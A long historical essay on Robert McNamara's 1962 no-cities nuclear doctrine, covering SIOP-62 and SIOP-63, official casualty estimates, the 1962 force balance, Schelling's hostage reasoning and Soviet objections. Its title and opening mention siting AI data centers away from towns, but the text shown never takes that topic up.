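# Sparing cities in nuclear war: the no-cities doctrine, its critics, and its use as a model for siting AI data centers

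## How cities became nuclear targets

The no-cities doctrine, or city avoidance, is the policy of sparing an enemy's cities at the start of a nuclear war so that the enemy has a reason to spare one's own. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, proposed it in 1962. The doctrine raises the broader question of whether rivals can agree, without a treaty, to keep a war away from civilians. Britain and Germany showed similar restraint for a few months after September 1939, before each began bombing the other's cities. The question has now come up again over large AI data centers, which some people propose building far from towns so that an attack on them would kill fewer civilians.

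When McNamara took office in January 1961, American officers had just finished the plan he would argue against. It called for striking airfields and cities in the Soviet Union, China and their allies with more than 3,000 nuclear weapons in one coordinated attack.

### Basic terms

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons. In 1956 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's long-range bombers, ranked more than 1,100 airfields in the Soviet bloc by the urgency of destroying them. Bykhov, a bomber base in what is now Belarus, was first on the list.

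Countervalue targeting means attacking what an enemy society values, chiefly its cities and industry. Moscow came first on the U.S. Strategic Air Command's (SAC) list of some 1,200 cities. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published the list in 2015 and found that the targets in Moscow included power grids, penicillin production and an item that SAC entered as "population".

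A first strike opens a nuclear exchange, and its natural targets are weapons still on the ground, such as those at a Soviet missile site. A second strike is retaliation with whatever weapons survive the first. By then many of the enemy's bombers may have taken off, so a small surviving force could do more harm to a city such as Leningrad than to an empty runway.

Collateral damage is harm to civilians from an attack aimed at something else. Ellsberg (2009) reports in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that, when he was a Pentagon consultant, official forecasters expected fallout from strikes on the submarine pens at Leningrad to wipe out neutral Finland. The pens were a counterforce target, but such terms describe what an attacker aims at and are a poor guide to who would die.

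### From area bombing to a single plan

In 1945 American bombers burned large parts of Tokyo and dozens of other Japanese cities, then destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. The thinking behind such raids dated back to at least 1940, when Major Muir Fairchild argued in a lecture at the Air Corps Tactical School that attacks on a country's economy should frighten civilians so badly that they would force their government to give in. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) at first took the same approach to the Soviet Union and put cities and industry at the top of its target list.

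Soviet nuclear weapons reversed the order of targets. Once Soviet bombers could carry atomic bombs long distances, bombers from any airfield that survived the first hours might attack the United States or its allies. Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) therefore divided a war into two phases, first attacking "air power" and then carrying out the "systematic destruction" of everything else.

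The plan now put cities second, after air power. But the planners defined air power to include headquarters, aircraft factories, fuel stores and atomic research centers, so Moscow alone held dozens of first-phase targets. For targets of this kind, SAC wanted bombs of 1.7 to 9 megatons, exploded at ground level, where they produce the most fallout. (One megaton is about 70 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.) The first phase might have destroyed most of Moscow before the second began.

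National policy moved in the same direction. According to the Joint Staff Historical Office, President Eisenhower's "New Look" redirected US strategy toward long-range retaliatory power. Its best-known element was massive retaliation, the threat to answer Soviet aggression with a huge nuclear attack, even if the aggression was not nuclear. A Soviet army marching into West Berlin, for example, might trigger such an attack.

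By 1960 the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the regional commanders each had their own nuclear war plans, which often covered the same targets. The Eisenhower administration ordered the plans merged, and a joint staff under SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62). It took effect in April 1961. In *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff explained to Kennedy that Power's staff had started with more than 80,000 possible targets and cut these to 3,729 installations. Because one bomb could destroy several neighboring installations, 1,060 aim points were enough to cover them all. At full strength the plan used 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons.

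The planners also used more weapons to raise the chance of reaching each target. Eisenhower had asked for at least a 75 percent chance of delivering a weapon to each one, and the staff achieved an average of 85 percent, according to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007). Under the plan's damage criteria, a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had wrecked, would have received three 80-kiloton bombs.

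### Why the plan left a president so little choice

Planners deliberately mixed cities with military targets. Study 2009, a government study, had compared retaliating against military targets only, against cities and industry only, and against an "optimum mix" of both. It found shortcomings in the first two options and no major ones in the mix, which Eisenhower approved in February 1960. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, regarded the resulting plan as a refinement of SAC's earlier plans and thought its much-advertised computer scoring of targets mattered far less than the planners' own judgment.

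SIOP-62 had 14 options, which differed in preparation time, from none to 14 hours or more, and therefore in how many bombers and missiles would be ready. The target list was the same whether the United States struck first or retaliated, and it included China whether or not China had entered the war. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected to this, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004).

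Kennedy could formally have ordered the cities spared. The Joint Chiefs told him in September 1961 that he could withhold direct attacks on them, but that doing so would be gravely risky. The attack worked in waves, with the first bombs destroying air defenses to open corridors for later aircraft, so removing one part weakened the others. Weapons held back might not survive on their bases, and no one could rework the plan quickly once it had begun.

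The Chiefs also doubted that Soviet leaders would notice an attempt to spare their cities. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, but many of these were close to cities, and fallout would spread from all of them. The Chiefs concluded that limiting the attack to military targets had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure."

A week earlier, the White House aide Carl Kaysen (1961) had examined military planners' assumptions in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*. Planners widely expected the Soviet Union to hit American cities whatever the United States did, so they saw no need to be selective in their own targeting. Kaysen found no sign that anyone had seriously considered whether American targeting might influence Soviet targeting. A no-cities policy depends on that possibility. An enemy whose cities are all under attack has no cities left to save by holding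 fire, and SIOP-62 kept no reserve force to threaten cities later.

Kaysen also recorded a better argument for rigidity that officers rarely voiced. A surprise attack might leave only a fraction of the US force and cut its communications. Scattered survivors could still carry out one simple plan that everyone knew, but having several options might leave them unsure what to do, or tempt the Soviet Union to risk an attack. This was a reasonable worry in 1961, when most American weapons sat on exposed bases, but the argument weakens as forces become harder to destroy. SIOP-63, the successor plan of August 1962, already had options that spared cities in the first strikes.

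### The official death estimates

Two sets of official figures for the plan date from 1961, or rather one survives on paper and a participant remembers the other.

The Joint Chiefs produced the surviving set in June, during the crisis over Soviet pressure on West Berlin. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that they expected the full force to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, or about 108 million of 217 million people (54 percent would actually be 117 million). They also expected 104 million deaths in China and 2.6 million in Poland. The smaller alert force, which could leave at short notice, would kill about 80 million people in the Soviet Union. Kaysen's memo gives the same percentages and puts total casualties in the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies at 4 million.

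His notes on the method show errors in both directions. The figures covered only the first 72 hours of fallout and made a generous allowance for shelter, which lowered them. Burr (2023) describes an older estimate that shows how much the cutoff matters. In 1958 a secret subcommittee of the National Security Council forecast 71 million immediate deaths in the communist countries from a US counterattack, and 196 million after 30 days. The 1961 calculations also assumed that at least one weapon reached every aim point and made no deduction for American bases lost to a Soviet attack, which raised them. If the Soviet Union had struck first, the toll from retaliation might have been much lower. Official estimates of this kind also tended to leave out American deaths, although planners expected at least 16 million casualties in the United States.

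Ellsberg's figures are much higher. In the spring of 1961 he drafted a question to the Joint Chiefs, sent in Kennedy's name, asking how many people their plans would kill in the Soviet Union and China. By his account, the answer was 275 million within hours, rising to 325 million after six months. A second answer brought the total to about 600 million. It added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million from fallout in Western Europe (depending on the wind), and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries nearby, such as Finland, Austria, India and Japan.

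Burr notes that no one has yet found the document. The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. Ellsberg's figure for the first hours exceeds the 212 million that the Joint Chiefs' June report gives for the Soviet Union and China together, so counting fallout deaths over a longer period cannot explain the difference. The gap is even wider for Eastern Europe, where Kaysen's 4 million was 4 percent of the population of the countries concerned and 100 million deaths would have been nearly everyone. Until the document is found, 212 million is the safer number to use, because the 600 million figure rests on the recollection of a witness, though a well-placed one.

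Neither set of figures included the effects of fire. Ellsberg relies on *Whole World on Fire* by the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden, which traces the omission to planners who thought fire too hard to predict and measured destruction by blast. The firestorm from a large weapon can reach two to five times as far as the blast damage. Ellsberg suggests that counting fire would at least double the deaths, to a billion or more. That cannot be right for Soviet city-dwellers, since the official calculation already counted 71 percent of them as casualties, but there is little doubt that leaving out fire made the totals too low.

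### The balance of forces in 1961 and 1962

All these figures describe what the United States could do to other countries. The Soviet Union could do far less in return, and American officials had only just learned the size of the gap.

Americans had feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor for some years. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the intelligence agencies' 1960 forecasts for mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on launchers, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. In September 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), cut the number to between 10 and 25 launchers. SIOP-62 included 79 American ICBMs and 80 missiles on submarines.

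Both sides added missiles over the next year. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counted what each could have used against the other's homeland in October and November 1962:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 182 | about 42 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 112 | none |
| Bombers | 1,479 | about 160 |
| Nuclear weapons ready for these and other long-range missions | about 3,500 | about 300 |
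| Total stockpile, all types | about 26,400 | about 3,300 |

The bomber row somewhat overstates the difference because the American total includes medium bombers, while the Soviet total leaves out several hundred medium-range Badgers that Kaysen had counted as a possible threat. The Soviet weapons total is also uncertain and may have been as high as 500, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kristensen and Norris, 2012). Neither point changes the overall imbalance much. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov later recalled that Premier Nikita Khrushchev and his advisers believed they were outnumbered by about 17 to 1.

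London and Paris were more exposed to Soviet attack than Chicago was at the time. The Soviet Union had more than 550 shorter-range missiles, many of them probably aimed at European targets. Norris estimates that each side could have used roughly 500 weapons in a war confined to Europe and the western Soviet Union.

The balance was so lopsided that the United States could consider disarming the Soviet Union. Kaysen's memo sketched a surprise raid on 88 aim points, all bomber bases and missile sites. It required only 41 bombers to reach their targets and might kill between 500,000 and a million people. Kaysen acknowledged that many of its assumptions were untested. The Joint Chiefs expected that even if the United States struck first with SIOP-62, only 42 percent of Soviet long-range striking forces would suffer severe damage. Kaysen estimated that if the surviving forces delivered even a few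 megatons on American cities, most obviously New York and Chicago, they would kill between 5 and 13 million people.

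## McNamara's 1962 proposal to spare cities

McNamara reasoned that despite the American advantage, even a surprise attack would probably leave the Soviet Union with some nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders would choose where to send them. He wanted to give those leaders a reason to spare cities.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) shows how much the American death toll could depend on the Soviet Union's choice of targets. In one case, the United States launched a surprise first strike. 62 million Americans would die if Soviet commanders then fired at cities, compared with 26 million if they fired at military targets with bombs exploding at ground level.

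### From RAND to the Pentagon

Much of the thinking behind the proposal came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. The political scientist Bernard Brodie seems to have been the first person there to have the idea. The military history site Weapons and Warfare credits him with the original concept and his former student William Kaufmann with developing it. The idea also appeared outside RAND. In January 1955 Richard Leghorn, a former Air Force reconnaissance officer, published an article called "No Need to Bomb Cities to Win War".

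In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked their RAND colleagues whether reliably deterring a surprise attack would make general war so unlikely that the United States need not prepare to fight one. Striking enemy weapons and protecting civilians might limit the damage and help end a war on better terms, but they asked whether such measures were necessary or feasible. They also asked whether American weapons should be aimed at cities or at forces. They thanked Brodie, Kaufmann and the economist Thomas Schelling for their advice, along with Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven, who both later worked for McNamara.

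Hitch and Enthoven arranged for Kaufmann to brief McNamara, the new secretary, on 10 February 1961. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes an earlier briefing, on 26 January, at which McNamara heard about a Pentagon study of strategic weapons. The briefers had little confidence that attacks on Soviet forces alone could keep damage to the United States within acceptable limits, even if the United States struck first. Kaufmann suggested that if American strikes could not disarm the Soviet Union, Soviet restraint might still protect American cities, and the United States could try to obtain that restraint by offering its own.

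According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*, McNamara made this the official targeting doctrine the same month. He can only have intended or ordered the change then, because SIOP-62 stayed in force until August 1962.

Kaufmann became a Pentagon consultant and, as Li (2016) recounts, one of the first civilian strategists to gain real influence over its decisions. McNamara's interest in their work was partly temperamental. Shapley (2013), in *Promise and Power*, argues that the RAND analysts' detached language appealed to him because he wanted to be able to act rationally and control strong emotions if war came. SIOP-62 would have left him very few choices to make in a war.

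### Cities as hostages

Schelling gave the best-known account of why an attacker might gain more by sparing a city than by destroying it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he compared the nuclear balance to the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which each ruler held people the other wanted back alive. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he applied similar reasoning to a war already under way.

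The argument depends on timing. Bombers on a runway are urgent targets because they may leave within minutes. A city stays where it is and has little effect on the first days of a nuclear war, so an attacker loses little by waiting. A country that can destroy Kiev on Monday can usually still destroy it on Thursday, and destroying it on Monday gives up whatever the threat might have achieved.

A threat of this kind must come with a promise. Schelling gave the example of a gunman who warns that he will shoot if his victim takes another step. The warning works only if the victim believes that standing still is safe. Likewise, a Soviet premier would have to believe that the United States would destroy Leningrad if he struck Chicago and spare it if he did not. American planners in 1961 had focused on the threat and done almost nothing about the promise.

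The approach also had a fallback, which was probably its best feature. If Soviet leaders ignored the offer and struck American cities, the United States could still use its remaining weapons against Soviet cities. A supporter could therefore say that trying restraint first gave up very little. This is right as long as those weapons survive and the offer does not make war more likely.

Schelling's reasoning does not require attacks on Soviet missiles, since a country could spare enemy cities and missiles alike. McNamara combined city avoidance with counterforce because a missile destroyed on the ground could not reach an American city if restraint failed.

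### The Athens and Ann Arbor speeches

McNamara hinted at the proposal in February 1962, when he told a meeting of lawyers in Chicago that a large protected reserve would give an enemy a reason to avoid American cities. On 5 May he described the proposal in secret to NATO's foreign and defense ministers in Athens. In June he gave a public version to graduating students at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor.

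In his Ann Arbor speech, *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) said that the United States had decided to approach nuclear war, as far as feasible, much as it had approached conventional war. If a major attack on NATO led to nuclear war, the main military objective should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population." The alliance would keep enough striking power in reserve to destroy an enemy society "if driven to it", which would give an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare Western cities. The offer was conditional, and McNamara never promised that Soviet cities would be safe regardless of what happened to American ones.

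McNamara also gave reasons to plan for a war that no rational government would start. Governments often misjudge how others will react, he argued, and even leaders who reason well may be wrong about the facts. Such mistakes could lead to war however strong the deterrent was, and he thought it irresponsible to have no plan for limiting the damage. But he told the students that all the allies would almost certainly "suffer deeply" in a major nuclear war, and that the strategy offered only "some hope" of reducing the harm.

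Shapley reports that McNamara had given the ministers in Athens numbers, comparing 25 million American deaths with 75 million and calling the lower figure "preferable". Both figures match the Pentagon's February estimates for a Soviet first strike in 1966. Those estimates also covered deaths in Western Europe and the Soviet Union. The table shows the estimated deaths, in millions, if the Soviet Union attacked without warning and the United States struck back at the same kinds of target.

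| Targets on both sides | United States | Western Europe | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military targets and cities | 75 | 115 | 65 |
| Military targets only, bombs exploding at ground level | 56 | 85 | 21 |
| Military targets only, bombs exploding in the air over unprotected targets | 25 | 15 | 10 |

On these figures, restraint on both sides could save 100 million Western Europeans, so they had even more to gain from the doctrine than Americans did.

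But the reduction by two-thirds that McNamara described to the ministers was close to the best he could hope for, because the figure of 25 million American deaths came from the most favorable case in the table. If the bombs exploded at ground level, the extra fallout would reduce the saving to 19 million Americans and 30 million Western Europeans, which would still be an excellent reason to spare cities. Soviet planners would decide whether their bombs exploded in the air or on the ground, and the Strategic Air Command had wanted ground bursts for many of its own targets. The estimates also assumed that about 80 percent of Americans and Soviet citizens would have improvised protection from fallout. Without it, casualties in the two countries would be 50 to 80 percent higher.

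McNamara changed some of his wording between the two speeches. At Athens he based his hopes of limiting damage on "nuclear superiority" and a controlled response. At Ann Arbor he spoke of nuclear "strength", perhaps because he knew that Soviet officials would read the speech. He had also been blunter with the ministers at Athens about short-range weapons. Smith, in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Goodpaster*, thought McNamara had clearly implied there that tactical nuclear weapons would be less useful in future. McNamara told the students at Ann Arbor only that the weapons in Europe were "one resource among many".

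NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017) reprints the communiqué the ministers issued at the end of the Athens meeting. They welcomed American assurances that nuclear weapons would remain available for Europe's defense, noted the commitment of Polaris missile submarines to NATO, and set up procedures for sharing information about the role of nuclear weapons. They did not mention sparing cities. A secret offer of restraint could hardly influence the Soviet Union, so McNamara eventually had to make it public, and the Ann Arbor speech was therefore part of the strategy as well as a description of it. Kaufmann suggested in a 1990s television interview that Kennedy had approved the speech over the objections of his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy.

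### The argument against separate allied nuclear forces

McNamara also argued in the speeches against allies having independent nuclear forces. Britain already had nuclear bombers, and France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, was building a force of its own.

McNamara first objected that such forces would not deter. A small force might be inaccurate, or vulnerable on the ground and in the air, and a major power could counter it. If Soviet leaders thought that an ally might use its weapons independently, they would have a reason to destroy those weapons early in a crisis. McNamara also saw no good way to use such a force once a war had begun. Firing it at Soviet cities would be "tantamount to suicide", and firing it at military targets would barely affect the outcome. He added that each new national force would encourage other countries to build their own.

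Independent allied nuclear forces would have caused some problems under any strategy, but the no-cities doctrine made them more serious, because one ally acting alone could undo the restraint of all the others. A small force is useful mainly against cities, which are large and cannot move. If France had bombed Moscow while the United States was sparing it, any surviving Soviet leaders would have lost the most important city the United States was holding hostage, and with it much of their reason to hold back. They might not have known or cared whose bomb it was.

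McNamara concluded that NATO needed a single target plan and central control over both the first strikes and the reserve. In practice this meant American control, since the United States owned nearly all the weapons. In exchange he offered the allies a larger role in making nuclear policy and pointed to the five Polaris submarines that Washington had already committed to NATO. He also asked them for stronger conventional forces. He said that the Soviet advantage in Europe was "by no means overwhelming" and that a nuclear response might be inappropriate or not believable in the conflicts most likely to occur there.

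### What each step required

In the war McNamara described, the United States would begin by striking Soviet missiles, bombers and submarine bases. To do this it had to know where they were and hit them before they were used. In February 1962, the Pentagon projected how such strikes would fare in mid-1967. If the Soviet Union struck first and the United States had 15 minutes' warning, the Pentagon expected American weapons to destroy 98 percent of unprotected intercontinental missile sites and 97 percent of bomber bases. It expected them to destroy only 42 percent of 100 hardened missile sites, even with four warheads assigned to each, and only 18 percent without warning. Many of the remaining missiles might already have been fired, but each one still in its silo could destroy a city.

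During these attacks, American forces would have to spare Soviet cities. That required a plan prepared in advance that left cities out, and military targets far enough from cities that attacks on the two could be told apart. The Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy in 1961 that many targets were too close. Moscow was especially difficult because bombing its headquarters might cripple the Soviet war effort, but would also destroy the city Soviet leaders most wanted to keep and perhaps kill the only people who could order a ceasefire.

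The threat to Soviet cities would come from weapons held in reserve during the war. McNamara thought Polaris submarines "peculiarly well-suited" to the job because an enemy could not easily find them at sea. In its estimates for wars confined to military targets, the Pentagon kept a newer Polaris missile, the A-3, in reserve for bargaining over an end to the war. Firing these missiles at Soviet cities would kill another 30 to 35 million people. The reserve had to survive the first exchanges, as did a president or successor with the authority to use it and some means of reaching the submarines. The strategy would also fail if a submarine crew lost contact and fired on its own initiative.

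Soviet leaders also had to understand what the United States was doing. According to the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a digest of McNamara's views, the success of controlled response depended heavily on telling potential enemies as much as possible about American capabilities and intentions, in the hope that self-interest would lead them to plan similarly. But if the Soviet Union had only a single all-out plan, a premier who accepted McNamara's argument during a war would have had no way to act on it. The two governments also had no direct communications line until 1963.

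Finally, the two sides would have to agree to stop. Intrawar deterrence is the use of threats to limit an enemy's actions after a war has begun, and here the threat was that Soviet cities would be next. For that threat to end the war, the United States had to offer terms that Soviet leaders preferred to further fighting, and both governments had to keep enough control over their forces to make a ceasefire hold. McNamara said little about those terms at Ann Arbor, which seems a large omission for a strategy meant to end in a bargain.

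McNamara's later record gives some reason to doubt this step. Shapley links his interest in nuclear bargaining to the bombing of North Vietnam that began in 1965, which he and others designed on similar principles of controlled escalation. That campaign lasted more than three years without forcing North Vietnam to accept American terms. The comparison is loose, since the United States never threatened to destroy every North Vietnamese city at once, but it shows that an opponent can understand a threat and still refuse to give in.

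### What SIOP-63 changed

SIOP-63, which replaced SIOP-62 two months after the Ann Arbor speech, contained five alternative strikes. Burr links them to McNamara's search for alternatives to attacking cities and industry.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS 5056/314* outlines how the new plan was meant to work. The plan assigned targets and weapons separately for each attack option and forecast the damage from each. It included a section on "withhold capabilities", the means of leaving out part of an attack, and set procedures for positive control, under which bombers could fly toward their targets but needed a further order to attack.

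The plan that Richard Nixon inherited in 1969 also had five main options, and more is known about it. The National Security Archive describes one of them as a retaliatory strike on two groups of targets, code-named ALPHA and BRAVO. ALPHA consisted mainly of nuclear forces and BRAVO of other military targets outside cities. A third group, CHARLIE, covered cities and industry. In 1971 the ALPHA and BRAVO strike required 3,200 weapons for 2,100 installations. It left out the cities but needed about as many weapons as the whole of SIOP-62, which had used 3,267 and had horrified McNamara ten years earlier as a plan for what he called "spasm war".

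Withholds let a president remove targets from the option he chose. In the Nixon-era plan, he could exempt the main command centers in Moscow and Beijing to keep lines of communication open. He could also exempt entire countries, such as China, Poland or Romania, if they were not in the war. The power to exempt countries met the Marine commandant's objection to SIOP-62. SIOP-63 also had withholds, though perhaps not in exactly this form.

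Planners had to prepare all of this in advance. Burr describes timing sheets that showed how each bomber and missile would reach its target without being destroyed by another American weapon. Reserves also left fewer weapons for the first strikes, so a commander short of reliable missiles had to choose between hitting more Soviet bases and holding more missiles back to threaten cities. In 1964 a review by the Joint Chiefs of Staff found that the guidance for the next plan, SIOP-64, had assumed more reliable missiles than the planners ended up with. If the guidance had been more specific, the weaker force might have been unable to meet all of it.

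The new options still allowed the United States to strike before it was attacked. Weapons and Warfare claims that McNamara persuaded Kennedy to rule out starting a nuclear war, but this is hard to reconcile with the plans. The National Security Archive found that preemption "was always an option", although it depended on intelligence that a Soviet attack was coming. A Soviet planner who knew this had some reason to wonder whether the strikes on military targets were meant to limit a war or to win one by surprise.

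### A simple model of the incentive

A short calculation shows what the doctrine needed Soviet leaders to believe. It is only an illustration, and most of its numbers are invented.

Let q1 be the chance, in the Soviet leaders' own estimate, that the United States hits their cities if they strike American ones. Let q0 be the chance that it hits their cities even if they hold back. L is their loss if their cities are hit, and G is whatever they would gain by striking American cities, such as slowing the production of weapons or satisfying a desire for revenge. Striking then has an expected cost of q1 × L − G, and holding back has an expected cost of q0 × L. They do better to hold back if the second cost is smaller, which means that

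(q1 − q0) × L > G

Suppose L is 30 million deaths, the low end of the Pentagon's estimate for the Polaris reserve. Suppose also that Soviet leaders value the gain from striking American cities as highly as saving 6 million of their own people (G = 6) and put the chance of retaliation at 90 percent (q1 = 0.9).

| Chance of being hit despite holding back (q0) | Expected deaths avoided by holding back, in millions | Better choice for Soviet leaders |
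|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | Spare American cities |
| 0.4 | 15 | Spare American cities |
| 0.7 | 6 | Either |
| 0.8 | 3 | Strike American cities |
| 0.9 | 0 | Strike American cities |

The incentive shrinks as q0 approaches q1, and in this example it is no longer enough once q0 passes 0.7. Soviet leaders then strike even though the chance of retaliation is still 90 percent, because they expect to lose their cities whatever they do.

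A larger reserve that doubled L to 60 million would restore the balance at a q0 of 0.8, but no reserve is large enough when q0 equals q1, because the left side of the inequality is then zero. SIOP-62, which included cities in its standard attack, came close to this case. Moving to SIOP-63 could lower q0, but only if Soviet leaders knew about the change and believed it.

The incentive to hold back can also fail because q1 is too low. If a Soviet attack destroyed most of the reserve or cut it off from its commanders, q1 might drop to 0.2. With q0 at 0.1, holding back would then save an expected 3 million lives, too few to outweigh the gain from striking. McNamara insisted on protected submarines to keep q1 high, and the unused options in the war plan were meant to keep q0 low.

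The model also gives a rough estimate of the harm that an independent allied force might do. If there is a 30 percent chance that France bombs Soviet cities whatever the United States and the Soviet Union do, q1 rises from 0.9 to 0.93 and q0 from 0.1 to 0.37. The gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.56, and the deaths avoided by holding back fall from 24 million to about 17 million. This overstates the effect of a small force, which could not have destroyed as much as the Polaris reserve, but unauthorized launches and stray bombs would also reduce the number of deaths avoided.

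The United States faced the same calculation in reverse. Its q0 was the chance that Soviet weapons would hit American cities even if it spared Soviet ones, and Kaysen had found that American planners in 1961 put that chance very high. If each government expects the other to strike cities regardless, both have reason to strike, and their expectations prove correct. Restraint can be the better choice for both if each expects it from the other. McNamara used two speeches and a revised war plan to try to move the two hostile governments from the first set of expectations to the second, but the Soviet government soon publicly rejected the idea.

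## Why the Soviet Union and some allies rejected it

Nikita Khrushchev attacked the proposal on 10 July 1962, less than four weeks after McNamara presented it at Ann Arbor, in a speech later published as *World Congress for General Disarmament and Peace* (1963). He and several Soviet officers dismissed it as an attempt to write "rules" for nuclear war. Nine days later Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, replied to McNamara in the military newspaper *Red Star* in an article titled "A Suicidal Strategy".

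The fullest Soviet answer came in *Military Strategy*, a book by fifteen officers led by Sokolovsky. The first edition appeared in 1962, too early to deal with the speech, and RAND translated it the next spring as *Soviet Military Strategy* (1963). A second edition in October 1963 added about five pages on American counterforce strategy. Four of the officers also answered RAND's introduction in *Red Star*, complaining of slander. Two RAND analysts translated and compared the main passages: Goure (1964), in *Notes on the Second Edition of Marshal V. D. Sokolovskii's "Military Strategy"*, and Wolfe (1964), in *Soviet Strategy at the Crossroads*.

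In *A postscript on the significance of the book "Soviet military strategy"* (1963), Wolfe judged that the book, which is not a war plan, was written mainly to inform Soviet readers and partly for propaganda. He also saw the text as a compromise in an unfinished argument among Soviet officials.

### A rule that favored the stronger side

Sokolovsky's team argued that a country's choice of targets depends largely on the weapons it has. Inaccurate missiles cannot hit launch pads or airfields, and a country with few missiles can use them only against large targets such as cities. Counterforce requires good reconnaissance, reliable communications, careful planning and surprise. It also requires many accurate missiles, because military targets far outnumber cities.

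This was a description of American strategy, but the Soviet Union was the country that lacked most of these things. In the fall of 1962 it had less than a quarter as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. Soviet officials claimed to be ahead, so they did not publish their best argument against McNamara, which would have required them to admit weakness. In February 1964 Marshal N. I. Krylov, who commanded the strategic missile forces, told the newspaper *Izvestiia* that he had "SUCH A QUANTITY" of missiles that he could destroy any aggressor, but he gave no number.

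Wolfe laid out the Soviet case against the doctrine. The Soviet Union had the smaller force, which gave it reason to avoid a strategy that uses up many missiles. Its designers had been building enormous bombs, some of 50 megatons or more, which frightened people but were useless for measured strikes on bases near towns. The Soviet Union also protected its missiles partly by hiding them, and a war limited to military targets would favor whichever side knew where the targets were.

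Khrushchev was more open about this in private. On 25 July 1962 he discussed an American disarmament plan with the departing US ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson. According to the National Security Archive's *Minutes of the Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev and U.S. Ambassador* (1962), he objected that a 30 percent cut in missiles meant nothing until each side knew the other's total, which would require inspections before any disarmament. He also objected that the plan would leave American bases near the Soviet border. He said it was impossible to accept "unequal terms". He was not discussing McNamara's speech, at least in this part of the conversation, but the complaint fits it well, because a rule worded the same for both sides can still put one of them at a much greater disadvantage.

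Given the forces of 1962, this objection was sound. It assumes that Soviet leaders cared more about deterring the United States from starting a war than about limiting the damage if one came. McNamara answered that Soviet cities would benefit too, which was true but did not address the imbalance.

### Preparing to strike first

In his *Red Star* article, Sokolovsky called the new strategy "concrete and practical evidence of preparation for a preventive war." A country that waits to be attacked before striking the enemy's missiles will find many of the silos empty. The second edition concluded that a strategy of winning by destroying the enemy's forces had to rest on surprise rather than retaliation.

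American plans to build more missiles made the charge more plausible. The same edition listed 200 American intercontinental missiles in 1963 and projected 1,190 by 1966, along with 656 missiles on submarines.

McNamara replied in December 1962 in an interview with the journalist Stewart Alsop, published in *The Alternatives to Total War*. He said the implications of his strategy were "exactly the opposite", because a country sure of being able to strike second is under no pressure to strike first. This is a good answer about American incentives, but a Soviet commander whose missiles might not survive an attack would still have a reason to fire early.

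The fear was better founded than American officials admitted at the time. The American Prospect (1994) reported that the US military had been preparing plans for a preemptive strike since 1957, and that military and intelligence chiefs presented an assessment of those plans to Kennedy in July 1961. Kaysen's sketch of a surprise raid came two months later. But none of this shows that McNamara wanted such a war. His own department expected it to kill tens of millions of Americans even if the United States struck first.

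The submarine missiles also count against the Soviet reading. Sokolovsky's team noted that Polaris was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a large city, and considered this a flaw in a strategy meant to spare cities. But McNamara wanted Polaris for the reserve, where accuracy mattered little. A government counting on a disarming surprise attack would have had less use for hundreds of inaccurate missiles hidden at sea. The Soviet authors either missed the reserve's role or chose to omit it, and without the reserve the proposal does look like a plan for a first strike.

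Soviet writers were not consistent about the danger either. They accused the United States of preparing a first strike, but in November 1963 Colonel V. Larionov, one of Sokolovsky's co-authors, argued with I. Glagolev that such a strike would fail because Soviet missiles, submarines and bombers were too scattered, hidden or ready to leave. Both claims were useful, the first for condemning the Americans and the second for deterring them.

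### Bases near cities

Sokolovsky objected in July 1962 that most military targets lie in or near cities. The second edition of *Military Strategy* repeated the point and argued that if the Americans were serious, they would start moving their own bases out of large cities. It then cited the American press for the view that such a move would itself look like preparation for an attack.

That last step is weak. Moving bases takes years, so unlike a sudden evacuation of civilians, it would be a poor sign that an attack was close. Another Soviet writer, Pechorkin, made a better case in the journal *International Affairs*. He argued that the US defense secretary would not tell Soviet planners where every target was, so they would have to cover wide areas with large warheads, which would inevitably hit cities in densely populated countries.

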